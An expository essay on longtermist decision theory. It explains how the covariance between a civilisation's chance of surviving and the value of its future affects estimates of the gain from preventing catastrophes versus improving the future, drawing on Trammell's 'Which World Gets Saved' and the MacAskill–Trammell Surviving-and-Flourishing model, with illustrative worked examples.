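# Covariance between survival and the value of survival in models of the long-term future

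## Why the product of two averages can be wrong

Longtermism is the view that the effects of present actions on the very long-term future matter a great deal. In its strong form, it holds that these effects matter more than anything else about the most important decisions. Longtermists often estimate the value of the future by multiplying the chance that civilisation survives the coming century by how good the future would be if it did. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses an 80% chance of survival and a future that, given survival, is 10% as good as the best feasible one. On those figures, removing every threat to survival would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future (20% × 10%). Making surviving futures as good as the best feasible one would add 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much. Such comparisons bear on whether money and careers should go to preventing catastrophes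 or to improving what comes after them.

Multiplying the average chance of survival by the average value of survival gives the right answer if dangerous worlds and safe worlds would, on average, turn out equally good, but they may not. A badly governed world may be more likely both to destroy itself and to waste whatever future it gets. Alternatively, dangerous worlds may have better futures, if the technologies that make ruin likely also make a far better future possible. In both cases the chance of survival and the value of survival vary together, and the product of their averages is wrong by an amount equal to their covariance. This error is often modest for the total value of the future, but it can be much larger for the value of preventing a catastrophe, as *Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell, 2018) points out: someone can think the future very valuable in expectation and still doubt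 the value of a future in which people narrowly averted some particular disaster.

An existential catastrophe is an event that fixes the value of the long-term future at or near zero, whether or not everyone dies. Extinction is the obvious case, but Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists others, such as a nuclear war after which a small population lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds, or a totalitarian regime that technology makes permanent. Definitions differ over how much value must be lost. Greaves counts any event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, and treats both 90% and 50% as reasonable readings of "large". *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025) uses a stricter test. The outcome must be within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where 100% is a best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th centile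 of a person's probability distribution over how good the future will be.

Multiplying the probability of survival by the value of survival leaves out whatever the future is still worth after a catastrophe. How much it leaves out depends on how strictly catastrophe is defined. With a 20% risk, the omitted value is at most 0.02% of the value of a best feasible future under Forethought's definition. Under the looser definition, a catastrophe could leave half of the value people had expected, and the product would omit it.

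Expected value is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability. A ticket with a 50% chance of paying 10 and a 50% chance of paying nothing has an expected value of 5. E[x] stands for the expected value of x.

A state of the world is one way the world might be, given what we know. For example, the world might be well run, with competent institutions and some ability to cooperate, or it might be badly run. Each state has its own chance that civilisation survives, s, and its own value of the future if it does, f, measured as a share of the value of a best feasible future. Because s is only a chance, civilisation might fail to survive in a well-run world or survive in a badly run one. f can be negative, since a surviving civilisation might do more harm than good in some states, and the algebra is the same.

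### The missing term

The figures in the following table are illustrative and come from no published estimate, though their averages match MacAskill's 80% and 10%.

| State | Probability | Chance of survival, s | Value if civilisation survives, f | s × f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | 50% | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.171 |
| Badly run | 50% | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.013 |
| Average | | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.092 |

The expected value of the future is the average of the last column, 0.092. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08, which is too low by 0.012.

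The 0.012 is the covariance between the chance of survival and the value of survival. It is calculated by multiplying the two quantities' distances from their averages in each state, then averaging the products. In the well-run state, the chance of survival is 0.15 above average and the value is 0.08 above average. In the badly run state, both are below average by the same amounts. The product is 0.012 in both states, since two negatives multiply to a positive, so the average is also 0.012.

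The general derivation takes one step more. Write s as its average plus a deviation a, and f as its average plus a deviation b. Then

s × f = E[s]E[f] + E[s]b + E[f]a + ab

Deviations from an average themselves average to zero, so the two middle terms vanish when one averages over the states. What remains is

E[sf] = E[s]E[f] + Cov(s, f)

where Cov(s, f) is the average of ab. The covariance term is positive when safer states are also better ones, and the product of averages is then too low. If the two values of f in the table changed places, so that the dangerous state was the promising one, the covariance would be −0.012 and the expected value of the future 0.068.

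People who use the shortcut sometimes defend it by assuming that survival and value are independent, but it only requires zero covariance. Suppose three equally likely states have survival chances of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Value depends on the chance of survival here, since it is highest in the middle state, but the covariance is zero, so the product of the averages is exactly right.

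### When S times F is exact

Multiplying the chance of survival by the value of the future is correct if that value is conditional on survival. Let S be the overall chance of survival, E[s], and let F be the expected value of the future given that civilisation survives. In the table, survival is more likely in the well-run state, so learning that civilisation has survived should raise the probability of that state from 50% to about 59%. F is therefore 0.115, and S × F = 0.80 × 0.115 = 0.092, the correct total.

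For any set of numbers, the expected value given survival, F, is E[sf]/E[s], so multiplying it by E[s] gives E[sf]. F already accounts for the covariance, so adding a covariance term would count the correlation twice. The SF model of MacAskill and Trammell, in which the value of the future is approximately Surviving times Flourishing, defines F in this conditional way. An objection to multiplication alone therefore does not apply to that model.

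The error comes from the value people use for F. An analyst might list the ways the century could go, assign each a probability, score the future that would follow from each, and take the weighted average of the scores. In the example, this gives 0.10. This method doesn't reduce the weight of states in which survival is unlikely. The mistake is easy to make because "how good will the future be if we survive?" can be read in two ways. An analyst can imagine that we survive while keeping the same probabilities for each state, or can treat survival as evidence about which state we are in and update the probabilities. Only the second reading gives the F that makes the product exact.

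The product can also be wrong when S and F come from different sources. In the notes to Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill supports the survival figure with a survey of AI researchers and with forecasting exercises. He supports the 10% with two philosophical essays he wrote with Fin Moorhouse. There may be no better way to get the two numbers, but F has to weight each state by its probability and by the chance of survival in it, both as estimated by whoever supplied S.

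Suppose a cautious forecaster accepts the table, while an optimist changes only its probabilities, giving the well-run state 80%. The optimist's value given survival is about 0.157. Multiplying this by the cautious forecaster's survival probability of 0.80 gives 0.125. But the cautious forecaster thinks the future is worth 0.092 and the optimist thinks it is worth 0.139, so the product matches neither estimate, even though both forecasters correctly answered the question they were asked.

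### What an intervention is worth

Decisions depend less on the total value of the future than on how much an action would add to it, and ignoring the covariance distorts estimates of that added value more than estimates of the total.

Take an intervention that raises the chance of survival by an amount d, which may differ from state to state, and leaves f alone. The expected value of the future goes from E[sf] to E[(s + d)f]. The gain is E[df], which is once more the average of a product, so the same identity applies:

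gain = E[d]E[f] + Cov(d, f)

An intervention's value thus depends on which states it raises the chance of survival in. The next table compares four ways of raising the average chance of survival by one percentage point in the two-state example. The shortcut of multiplying one point by the average value of 10% would give all four the same value, 0.1% of a best feasible future.

| Intervention | Rise in s, well run | Rise in s, badly run | Gain, as a share of a best feasible future |
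|---|---|---|---|
| Works only in the well-run state | 2 points | 0 | 0.18% |
| Equal rise in every state | 1 point | 1 point | 0.10% |
| Cuts the risk by 5% in every state | 0.25 points | 1.75 points | 0.04% |
| Works only in the badly run state | 0 | 2 points | 0.02% |

Multiplying the averages gives the right answer when the rise in survival probability, d, is the same everywhere, because Cov(d, f) is then zero, however strongly s and f vary together. A correlation between survival and value is therefore not by itself a reason to mark down every intervention that makes survival more likely.

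A proportional cut, which removes the same fraction of the risk in every state, behaves differently, and it is a natural way to think about making progress on a problem. Forethought prefers proportional reductions to absolute ones when it compares the scale of problems. The risk in a given state is 1 − s, so a cut by a fraction k raises survival there by k(1 − s). Dangerous states get most of the benefit, simply because they have more risk to remove. Putting this d into the formula, and using the fact that 1 − s falls exactly as s rises, gives for each unit of k

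(1 − E[s])E[f] − Cov(s, f)

In the example, this gives 0.02 − 0.012 = 0.008. Eliminating the risk would add 0.8% of the value of a best feasible future, rather than the 2% obtained by multiplying the averages.

The calculation for improving the future runs in parallel. If an intervention raises f by an amount g and leaves survival alone, it gains E[sg], because extra value counts only where civilisation lasts long enough to enjoy it. A proportional cut in the shortfall of value, 1 − f, gains per unit

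E[s](1 − E[f]) − Cov(s, f)

or 0.72 − 0.012 = 0.708. The covariance comes off here too. The shortfall is largest in the badly run state, and that is where a catastrophe is most likely to wipe out any improvement.

Both gains fall by the same 0.012, which is 60% of the gain from cutting risk but less than 2% of the gain from cutting the shortfall. MacAskill's ratio of 36 to 1 becomes 88.5 to 1 in this example. With a negative covariance of the same size, the ratio would fall to about 23 to 1.

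An analyst who uses the value given survival can still get a wrong answer. With F at 0.115, S × F is exact, and so is S(1 − F), the gain from closing the whole shortfall. But (1 − S)F, the estimated gain from eliminating the risk, is 0.023, which is nearly three times the true 0.008 and further off than the 0.02 from the plain averages. The estimate is too high because F describes the futures that would have survived anyway, while preventing a catastrophe saves futures that would not have.

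For a badly run world that ends in catastrophe, f is the value its future would have had if the catastrophe had not happened. That is why f can be 0.02 even though the world's actual future is worth nothing. Nobody will ever observe this counterfactual value. A historian in a surviving civilisation could in principle learn how good survival turned out to be, but only for a world that survived. Estimating the value of prevention also requires judgements about the worlds that did not survive.

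They also need states described finely enough. "Badly run" covers many possible worlds, and safety may be correlated with value within that category as well as across the two categories. Suppose half of the badly run worlds have a survival chance of 0.85 and a value of 0.03, and the other half 0.45 and 0.01. The category's averages are still 0.65 and 0.02, but the full covariance is 0.013, and the gain from eliminating all risk drops from 0.008 to 0.007. In general, the covariance across fine-grained states equals the covariance between the coarse categories plus the average covariance within them, and a two-row table includes only the first of these.

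### Three averages of f

Much of the confusion in this area comes from using "the value of the future" for three different averages. They are equal when the covariance is zero.

| Average | Formula | In the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted mean value | E[f] | 10% | How good would the future be if no catastrophe could happen in any state? |
| Survival-weighted mean value | E[sf]/E[s] | 11.5% | Given that civilisation survives, how good is the future likely to be? |
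| Risk-weighted mean value | E[(1 − s)f]/E[1 − s] | 4% | Given that a catastrophe would have happened but someone averted it, how good is the rescued future likely to be? |

The unweighted mean is the right multiplier for an equal rise in survival across all states. The survival-weighted mean is the F that makes S × F exact. The risk-weighted mean is the right multiplier for a proportional cut in risk. Multiplying 0.2 of risk by 0.04 gives the 0.008 found above. The risk-weighted mean is so low because seven in eight catastrophes in the example occur in the badly run state, so preventing a catastrophe probably preserves a badly run world.

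Each state's probability splits into a part where civilisation survives and a part where it does not, so the unweighted mean is an average of the survival-weighted and risk-weighted means, weighted by the overall chances of survival and catastrophe: 0.8 × 11.5% + 0.2 × 4% = 10%. When the covariance is positive, the survival-weighted mean is above the unweighted mean by Cov(s, f)/E[s], here 1.5 percentage points, and the risk-weighted mean is below it by Cov(s, f)/(1 − E[s]), here 6 percentage points. If survival is more likely than not, a given covariance therefore shifts the value of a rescued future more than the value of a surviving one, although a low overall risk also limits how large the covariance can be.

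Greaves distinguishes conditioning from counterfactual imaging for a different purpose, but the distinction fits the two readings of "if we survive". Conditioning on an event means learning that it happened and revising one's beliefs about everything it is evidence for. Conditioning on survival therefore shifts probability towards the safer states and gives the survival-weighted mean. Counterfactual imaging means supposing that the event happens and changing only what it would bring about. Imaging on survival leaves the probabilities of the states unchanged, so it gives the unweighted mean.

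### Correlation and joint causes

Preventing a catastrophe in the two-state example does not change f. The badly run world was going to have a poor future before anyone stepped in, and it still is. The rescue is only evidence about which of the two worlds it was. Trammell explained to a puzzled reader that if an effort turns out to have saved everyone from nuclear war, the world is probably more prone to nuclear war than people had thought, which is a bad sign for its future.

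Greaves describes a parallel case in which a dictatorship takes over the world and, unknown to its subjects, technology has made its rule permanent. When they find out, their expectations for the future fall sharply. But the discovery itself makes nothing worse, and Greaves prefers a definition on which the takeover is the catastrophe and the discovery is only evidence of it.

Calculating the gain E[df] takes ordinary causal reasoning, because it keeps the probability of each state fixed and changes only the chance of survival within it. Accepting that a rescued future has low value therefore doesn't require anyone to treat their own actions as evidence about how the future will go. Trammell leaves open whether the choice to work on preventing catastrophes should count as such evidence. It would under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory.

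The problem is different when one action changes both factors. Trammell's reader had in mind something like a bunker stocked with food, which saves civilisation only after bombs have destroyed most of it. The future that follows is poor partly because of the war that the bunker allowed people to survive. The rescue is worth less than f for a causal reason, and this would be true even if everyone knew exactly which state the world was in.

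*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) has a cleaner example. In it, terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone, and governments can form a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If the future given survival is worth 1 without the world government, forming it lowers the expected value from 0.99 to 0.95, so the action is a mistake even though it lowers the risk. The example doesn't involve correlation across states, since there is only one state.

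To handle such cases the same paper splits an action's effect in two. Let P be the probability of no existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future given none, with the subscript b for the status quo and x for the action:

change in expected value = (P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>)K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub>(K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>)

The paper calls the two parts existential impact and trajectory impact. For the world government they are +0.01 and −0.05. The split is exact, but because K is a survival-weighted mean, the trajectory impact can be misleading when the value of the future varies with its safety. In the two-state example, an action that eliminates all risk and leaves f unchanged in both states raises P from 0.80 to 1. It also lowers K from 0.115 to 0.10, because more badly run worlds now survive and bring down the average. The existential impact is 0.023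 and the trajectory impact is −0.015, for a total of 0.008. A reader could easily take the negative trajectory impact to mean that the action did some harm, even though it made no world's future worse.

Working state by state keeps the two things apart. If an action changes survival by d and value by g, the gain in each state is

(s + d)(f + g) − sf = df + sg + dg

and the expected gain is the average of this over all the states. For the world government, d is 0.01 and g is −0.05, so the three terms are 0.01, −0.0495 and −0.0005. For the action that eliminates all risk in the two-state example, g is zero in both states and only df remains. Correlation across states affects how the terms average out; a joint causal effect means that d and g are both different from zero for the same action. A real world government would probably involve both, since the states in which terrorists are most likely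 to succeed may also be the ones whose futures were worth least to begin with.

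## Asteroids and nuclear war: Trammell's question of which world gets saved

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a utilitarian can simplify "maximise expected utility" to "minimise existential risk". *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) presents a version of this idea as a rule of thumb called Maxipok. Under this rule, people acting out of concern for humankind as a whole should maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. The paper recommends both asteroid tracking and work to prevent nuclear war. By this rule, reducing the risk from asteroids by one percentage point is worth exactly as much as the same reduction in the risk from nuclear war.

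The economist Philip Trammell's *Which World Gets Saved*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2018, appears to be the first clear statement of why the two might differ. Trammell reported that neither MacAskill nor Toby Ord, another philosopher who works on existential risk, had thought of the point before he raised it with them. But one reader recalled a related idea from the researcher Seth Baum, that if civilisations recover quickly from collapse, it may be better for a violent one to destroy itself early, before it has the technology to wipe out whole species.

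### The step the maxim skips

The case for the maxim starts from the size of the future. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, which allows for at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, is then worth at least 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation, a hundred times a million lives. Trammell's post opens with this figure.

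Bostrom rightly starts from how much value would exist if the catastrophe did not happen, but he gives the same answer for every catastrophe. The maxim doesn't account for the possibility that the worlds nuclear war would destroy have different prospects from the worlds an asteroid would destroy. Bostrom comes close to this point when he notes that the benefit of reducing some risks depends on the expected value of the future conditional on avoiding them. But that expected value weights possible worlds by their chance of survival, while the value of prevention depends on an average weighted by their risk of catastrophe.

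Trammell distinguishes his point from two objections to preventing catastrophes. One is that the future may contain more pain than pleasure, so saving it would do harm. The other is that the same resources might do more good by improving the future. He told a reader, for example, that the resources needed to cut existential risk by 0.001% might instead make the future 0.002% better given survival. Both objections depend only on the future's average value. His point applies even when that average is high, because the worlds a particular programme saves may be far from average.

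### Peaceful and violent worlds

Trammell's example depends on an open question about human psychology. On one hypothesis, which he associates with the psychologist Steven Pinker, violence will keep declining until people live in permanent peace. On the other, some impulsiveness and anger will always remain and keep causing fights, mass torture and world wars. A reader objected that Pinker credits the decline to trade, social norms and women's growing power, and thinks people's violent instincts have hardly changed. Trammell replied that he meant the first hypothesis only as a claim about how far violence can decline. On the rival hypothesis, the decline stops somewhere, perhaps at one world war per century.

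The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody knows which hypothesis is true, and the long-term future is worth much more if the peaceful one is.
2. Nuclear war is more likely to end civilisation if the violent hypothesis is true. An asteroid impact is equally likely either way.
3. A programme to prevent nuclear war saves the future only if a war would otherwise have destroyed it.
4. The worlds it saves are therefore disproportionately violent ones, while asteroid deflection saves worlds of both kinds in proportion to their probability.
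5. A given reduction in existential risk is therefore worth more when it comes from asteroid deflection.

In the extreme case, violent futures are worse than no future at all, and Trammell compares the risk of world war to a fuse that cuts the power before the house burns down. Someone could then think the future has high expected value, support asteroid deflection, and still oppose the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risk. Bostrom also accepts that an existential catastrophe can be beneficial if it prevents a worse one that would otherwise be certain. Trammell's case requires only that war is more likely in the worlds with worse prospects, even if what would follow is uncertain.

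Trammell gives no figures. Those in the next table are illustrative, with the value of a peaceful future set at 1.

| | Probability | Risk of nuclear extinction | Value if violent futures are bad | Value if violent futures are mildly good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful world | 60% | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Violent world | 40% | 10% | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Unweighted mean value | | | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Risk-weighted mean value for nuclear war | | | −0.30 | 0.22 |

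The overall chance of nuclear extinction is 4.6% (0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10%), and violent worlds account for 87% of it. If violent futures are bad, a world rescued from nuclear war is worth (0.006 × 1 − 0.04 × 0.5)/0.046, or about −0.30, on average. Asteroids threaten both types of world equally, so a world rescued from an asteroid is worth about the average across all worlds, 0.40. The exact figure is 0.414 because some violent worlds saved from the asteroid will later destroy themselves, which raises the average when violent futures are bad.

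Preventing nuclear war does harm if violent futures are worth less than −0.15, but the future as a whole still has positive expected value as long as they are worth more than −1.5. Between those two values, a person should be glad that humanity is likely to survive but should not want to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

The ranking can change even if no future has negative value. Suppose that violent futures are worth a tenth as much as peaceful ones, and that a grant could prevent either a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction by asteroid or a 2 in 10,000 chance by nuclear war. By the maxim, the nuclear programme is twice as good. But the asteroid programme adds 64 millionths of the value of a peaceful future, and the nuclear programme adds only 43 millionths. Nuclear work would have to prevent about three times as much risk as asteroid work to be worth the same.

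A factor of three will rarely decide which of these two risks to prioritise in practice, because they differ so much in size. Bostrom considers extinction from an asteroid within a century extremely unlikely. In the milder version of the example, eliminating nuclear risk adds 0.010, and eliminating asteroid risk would add as much only if that risk were about 1.6%. The adjustment matters most when preventing a given amount of either risk costs about the same. In the harsher version, no difference in size can justify the nuclear programme, because preventing more nuclear war only does more harm.

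### What a catastrophe is evidence of

The argument works only if a catastrophe is evidence about something that will still affect the world long afterwards. Some readers doubted that nuclear war is such evidence. One pointed out that much of the risk comes from accidents, which do not show that people are violent. Trammell answered that the Nuclear Threat Initiative would still disproportionately save violent worlds if any of its effort went into preventing deliberate war. But he conceded that much of its work should also prevent accidents, and that its work may not differ much from asteroid deflection.

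The size of the concession depends on how common accidents are. Suppose both worlds face an additional 5% risk of accidental nuclear extinction, and a programme cuts accidental and deliberate risk by the same proportion. The value of a rescued world then rises from −0.30 to 0.06 in the harsher version and from 0.22 to 0.44 in the milder one. But accidents may not be wholly neutral, because an accidental launch requires weapons that are ready to fire, and a world of mistrustful states probably has more of them.

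Another reader argued that human behaviour can change. If someone was about to start a nuclear war, that is evidence about how people behave now, but people may learn to restrain their violent inclinations within decades and could change their biology within centuries. The reader compared Trammell's reasoning to letting a child keep a gun on the grounds that, if something goes wrong, the child would always have been reckless. Trammell accepted this as a good argument against putting much weight on his nuclear example. If half of the violent worlds would become peaceful after surviving, a world rescued from nuclear war is worth 0.35 in the harsher version. Preventing war is then clearly good, although the rescued world is still worth only half as much as an average world, which is worth 0.70.

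A malleable world also needs time to change, and it may not have enough. *Beyond Existential Risk* puts the chance that institutions, values or the distribution of power become effectively permanent this century at least as high as the chance of extinction. If that happens soon after a narrowly averted war, the people who nearly fought it will decide what becomes permanent.

The number of people needed to cause a catastrophe also affects how much we can infer from it about humanity. The same reader noted that if people differ widely, we can infer little about everyone else from one person's willingness to start a war. A virus released by a single terrorist is therefore weaker evidence about humanity than a war between governments. Bostrom describes a limiting case in which a discovery gives huge numbers of individuals the power to destroy civilisation and no defence exists. In a large enough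 population, somebody will use that power, however peaceful the rest are. Such a catastrophe would mainly be evidence that destruction is easy. This supports Trammell's reply that the link between risk and value could arise from technology as well as psychology. However, easy destruction lowers the value of a rescued world chiefly by making it likely to face the same danger again.

Another reader concluded from the terrorism case that defences that work against any technology might be better than defences specific to today's biology. If preventing a biological attack saved the world, then there are people able and willing to cause extinction, and they may turn to other weapons.

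Even preventing asteroid impacts is probably not quite neutral between better and worse worlds. Human psychology doesn't affect whether an asteroid heads for Earth, but a more cooperative world is more likely to deflect it without extra help. The worlds that need the help would therefore be somewhat worse than average.

Catastrophes also differ in what follows them. A reader posting as TianyiQ observed in 2021 that an exploding Earth would leave nothing behind, a pandemic might leave room for another intelligent species to evolve, and a hostile AI might spread through space. The gain from prevention is the value of the rescued future minus the value of whatever would have replaced it. If a successor species would be worth 0.2 on average after either an asteroid or a nuclear war, the gains in the milder version fall from 0.64 to 0.44 for preventing the asteroid and from 0.22 to 0.02 for preventing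 the war. The asteroid programme's advantage then grows from about 3 to 1 to about 25 to 1.

### Defences of the maxim

The most direct defence of the maxim in the thread was that people needn't think much about which world they are saving, because they can mostly judge the value of the long-term future from broad considerations. On this view, agents tend to seek what makes them happy, pleasure is probably no harder to create than pain, and a future society should contain more recreation and reward than punishment. Trammell thought it quite plausible that a full analysis would support the maxim for such reasons. Until someone does that analysis, he argued, "properly analyze the considerations" is a better simplification, unless one is very confident or thinks doom is very near. He also agreed with a compromise in which a few people study the question while most work to prevent catastrophes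 that would interrupt the study.

These broad considerations support a high average value for the future and make it less likely that violent futures are worse than nothing. But restoring the maxim would require the stronger claim that the future is worth about the same in states of the world with different levels of risk. In the milder version of the example, every surviving future is already assumed to be good.

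A second defence appeals to option value. Extinction is irreversible, whereas a civilisation that survives can decide later whether to continue, so it seems wise to save every world now and leave the decision to better-informed descendants. An October 2023 post, *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, points out that the inhabitants of a dystopia are the people least likely to be able or willing to coordinate to end it. In the harsher version of the example, preventing nuclear war would break even only if 70% of the violent worlds stopped themselves before doing any harm.

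Bostrom's definitions offer a third defence of Maxipok. His existential catastrophes include "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismal and cannot be put right. A permanently violent world with a dreadful future may already qualify. Preventing a nuclear war there would only replace one existential catastrophe with another, so it would not count as a success under Maxipok. On this reading, only 13% of averted nuclear wars would lead to an okay outcome, compared with 60% of averted asteroid impacts, so Maxipok would also favour asteroid deflection. But it would still treat saving a violent world as useless, even though doing so is harmful. Futures of intermediate value are also a problem, because a violent future worth 0.1 would count as either no better than extinction or as good as a peaceful one, depending on where the threshold for an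 okay outcome is set.

The maxim would be safe to follow if there were no intermediate futures. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption Dichotomy. Under it, the values of futures cluster either near zero or around some very high value, and nothing people do can move a future outside those clusters. Every world worth saving would then be worth about the same, so it would be enough to count them. The paper rejects Dichotomy partly because different groups may divide up future resources and put them to uses of very different value.

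### Programmes that save better worlds

The correlation can also raise a programme's value. One reader suggested moral circle expansion, or getting people to extend moral concern to more beings, as a way to improve the future without trying to change the chance of extinction. Trammell agreed that this avoids the danger of saving a bad world, and added that it might reduce existential risk in the long run, since a more compassionate world should have fewer wars. It would reduce risk only where it made people more compassionate, so the worlds it saved would be disproportionately good.

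Suppose such a campaign turns a violent world worth 0.1 into a peaceful one worth 1 and cuts its nuclear risk from 10% to 1%. The extra 9 percentage points of survival are worth 0.09 because the surviving world is peaceful. A disarmament programme that cut the risk by the same amount but left the world violent would gain 0.009. The campaign also gains 0.81 from improving the future in the 90% of cases where the world would have survived anyway. These figures assume success, and a campaign with a small chance of success could easily be worth less than a reliable disarmament programme.

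In his post, Trammell raises this as a question about "upstream" work, such as efforts to make people more cooperative. When a programme must first achieve something good to reduce risk, success at that first step is a reason to expect the world it saves to be better. Another reader compared the idea to mission hedging, an investment strategy that aims to pay out most when money would do the most good. Trammell accepted the comparison, since he wanted efforts to reduce risk to succeed in the worlds where survival is worth more.

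### Choices as evidence, and pivotal worlds

If a world's need for rescue is evidence about its future, the presence of people trying to rescue it may be evidence too. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects, while evidential decision theory evaluates it by how good one should expect the world to be on learning that one has done it. Trammell illustrates how the two can conflict with a person who expects that saving the world would do more harm than good, but who would become more optimistic about the future on noticing that they were trying to save it. Evidential decision theory could recommend the attempt, but causal decision theory would not.

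In the harsher version of the nuclear example, eliminating the risk of war lowers the expected value of the future from 0.414 to 0.40, so causal decision theory advises against it. Now suppose that a person's decision to eliminate the risk is evidence that the world is peaceful, and raises the probability of a peaceful world from 60% to 62%. The expected value given the act is then 0.43, so evidential decision theory recommends it. A shift of about one percentage point is enough to reverse the recommendation, even though the act does not make the world more peaceful. However, someone who already knows how much they care about preventing catastrophes may learn very little from acting on that concern, and the two theories would then usually agree.

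A reader raised a version of this with Trammell, asking why the decision to restrain malicious actors today shouldn't count as evidence that others will restrain them in future. Trammell declined to take a side because he didn't want to start a long debate about decision theory. His main argument does not depend on the answer.

Lukas Gloor, commenting in January 2022, found "something a bit fishy" in imagining only the worlds where one's own contribution is pivotal. He often used Trammell's reasoning when comparing longtermist projects, but was not sure that it had ever given him a useful conclusion. He suggested that it might undermine itself, because it matters most to people who are very uncertain about the future, and such people are badly placed to have much impact. An earlier reader had similarly doubted that the question deserved more than a few days' study, since it soon leads to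 problems such as whether a society recovering from near-extinction would be better or worse placed to build a great future. That reader still guessed that careful analysis would shift effort from nuclear war towards AI, where people also disagree about the value of rescued worlds.

Looking only at pivotal worlds is legitimate when an act's sole effect is to prevent the catastrophe, because worlds that would survive or perish regardless add nothing to the gain. It is a mistake when the act has other effects. For example, diplomacy that prevents nuclear war may also build institutions that improve the future in worlds where no war was coming. In the harsher version, removing 1% of the nuclear risk loses 0.00014 of the value of a peaceful future. If the same diplomacy also made every surviving world better by 0.0002, that would add about 0.00019, which exceeds the loss and makes the diplomacy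 worth doing.

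## The 2025 Surviving and Flourishing model

*The Basic Case for Better Futures* (Trammell and MacAskill, 2025) quantifies the argument of *Which World Gets Saved*, published seven years earlier. It is Forethought's supplement to a series of essays on whether longtermists should try to improve the futures in which civilisation survives, as well as trying to make survival more likely. Its SF model compares how much there is to gain from raising Surviving (S) and from raising Flourishing (F). The paper then applies the argument about which worlds get saved as a separate correction. In its example, the correction reduces the value of preventing catastrophes to about a fifth of what the main comparison implies.

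### From expected value to S times F

MacAskill and Trammell define value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. On their scale, a future in which all life from Earth dies out is worth 0, and a best feasible future is worth 1. They set aside everything that happens before 2100, because longtermists hold that the best action must be close to the best for what happens after that.

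1. Split the future by whether civilisation survives this century. Not surviving means that by 2100 something has locked in a future worth zero, so only the surviving branch adds any value.
2. Split the surviving branch by whether civilisation also survives for a much longer period, such as the next billion years. If almost all expected value lies in the far future, a civilisation that gets through this century and dies out later is worth roughly nothing by comparison. This leaves three factors: the chance of surviving this century, the chance of surviving later given survival this century, and the value of the future given both.
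3. Assume that the chance of later survival is the same whichever action people take. Multiplying the value of every option by the same constant doesn't change their order, so this factor can go.
4. Relax the definition of survival. Civilisation now survives if nothing has happened that essentially guarantees a future of near-zero value, meaning one within 0.1 percentage points of zero.

The result is

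EV′(future) ≈ S × F

where S is the chance of surviving this century in the relaxed sense, and F is the expected value of the future given survival in that sense both this century and afterwards. The prime is a reminder that the chance of later survival has dropped out.

The last step is there because of AI takeover. On many views, a future in which a misaligned AI takes over would be worth very little but not exactly nothing. Under the strict definition, civilisation would have "survived" such a takeover, and most existing longtermist work would count as work on F. The near-zero band moves the classic takeover scenarios back under S. The band also creates some odd distinctions, as a footnote in the collected edition, MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), concedes. Some AI takeovers and human coups count as failures to survive, while others count as survival with a low F. MacAskill and Trammell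 considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, but found that boundary too blurry. They also think a future outside human control could have substantial value, so scoring it as zero would be wrong.

Futures with astronomical amounts of suffering count as survival, so they lower F, and a state of the world that leads to one has a negative f. A pandemic that killed every human might also count as survival, because another species could evolve intelligence in the hundreds of millions of years the Earth has left. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that one would build a civilisation. They also think there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. That lowers F, since some of what our descendants might achieve would have happened without them.

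### What a percentage of value means

A best feasible future is only the 99.99th centile of a person's probability distribution, so values above 100% are possible. Lower percentages are based on gambles. In *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), a near-best future is more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and near-term extinction is better than getting the other future for certain. By the same reasoning, a future worth 10% is exactly as good as a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

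A badly run world that scores 1% might therefore still be a pleasant place to live. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happy and free lives, war has ended and nature has recovered. They argue that this world could still miss most of the achievable value, for instance by staying in one solar system when it could have filled a galaxy.

The benchmark comes from a person's beliefs, so it can shift when those beliefs change. Suppose someone learns that the world needed rescuing and concludes that even the best feasible future is only a tenth as good as they had thought. A rescued world worth 1.9% on the old scale would be worth 19% on the new one without being any better. MacAskill and Trammell avoid this by keeping the original benchmark fixed when they compare F before and after such news.

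### Later survival

When MacAskill announced the series in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025), a reader objected to the assumption about later survival. The reader argued that surviving this century is not enough, because a civilisation that never lowers its long-term risk will still go extinct and lose most of its potential. MacAskill replied that high long-term risk reduces the value of raising S and of raising F equally, so it does not change the comparison between them.

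That reply works if later survival is equally likely in every state of the world. If it isn't, saving more of the dangerous worlds changes the mix of worlds that reach 2100, and so changes their average chance of later survival, even if each world's own chance stays the same. MacAskill and Trammell accept that the assumption is not strictly true. They expect dropping it would strengthen the case for flourishing, partly because worlds that need saving this century are probably more dangerous in later centuries too. They also think the best ways to reduce long-term risk look more like work on F. MacAskill's example is making human decisions wiser and more competent.

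### The covariance is already in F

Because F is a survival-weighted mean, S × F already includes the covariance between survival and value. The model uses an approximation sign because futures inside the near-zero band, and civilisations that survive this century but not the later ones, have some small value.

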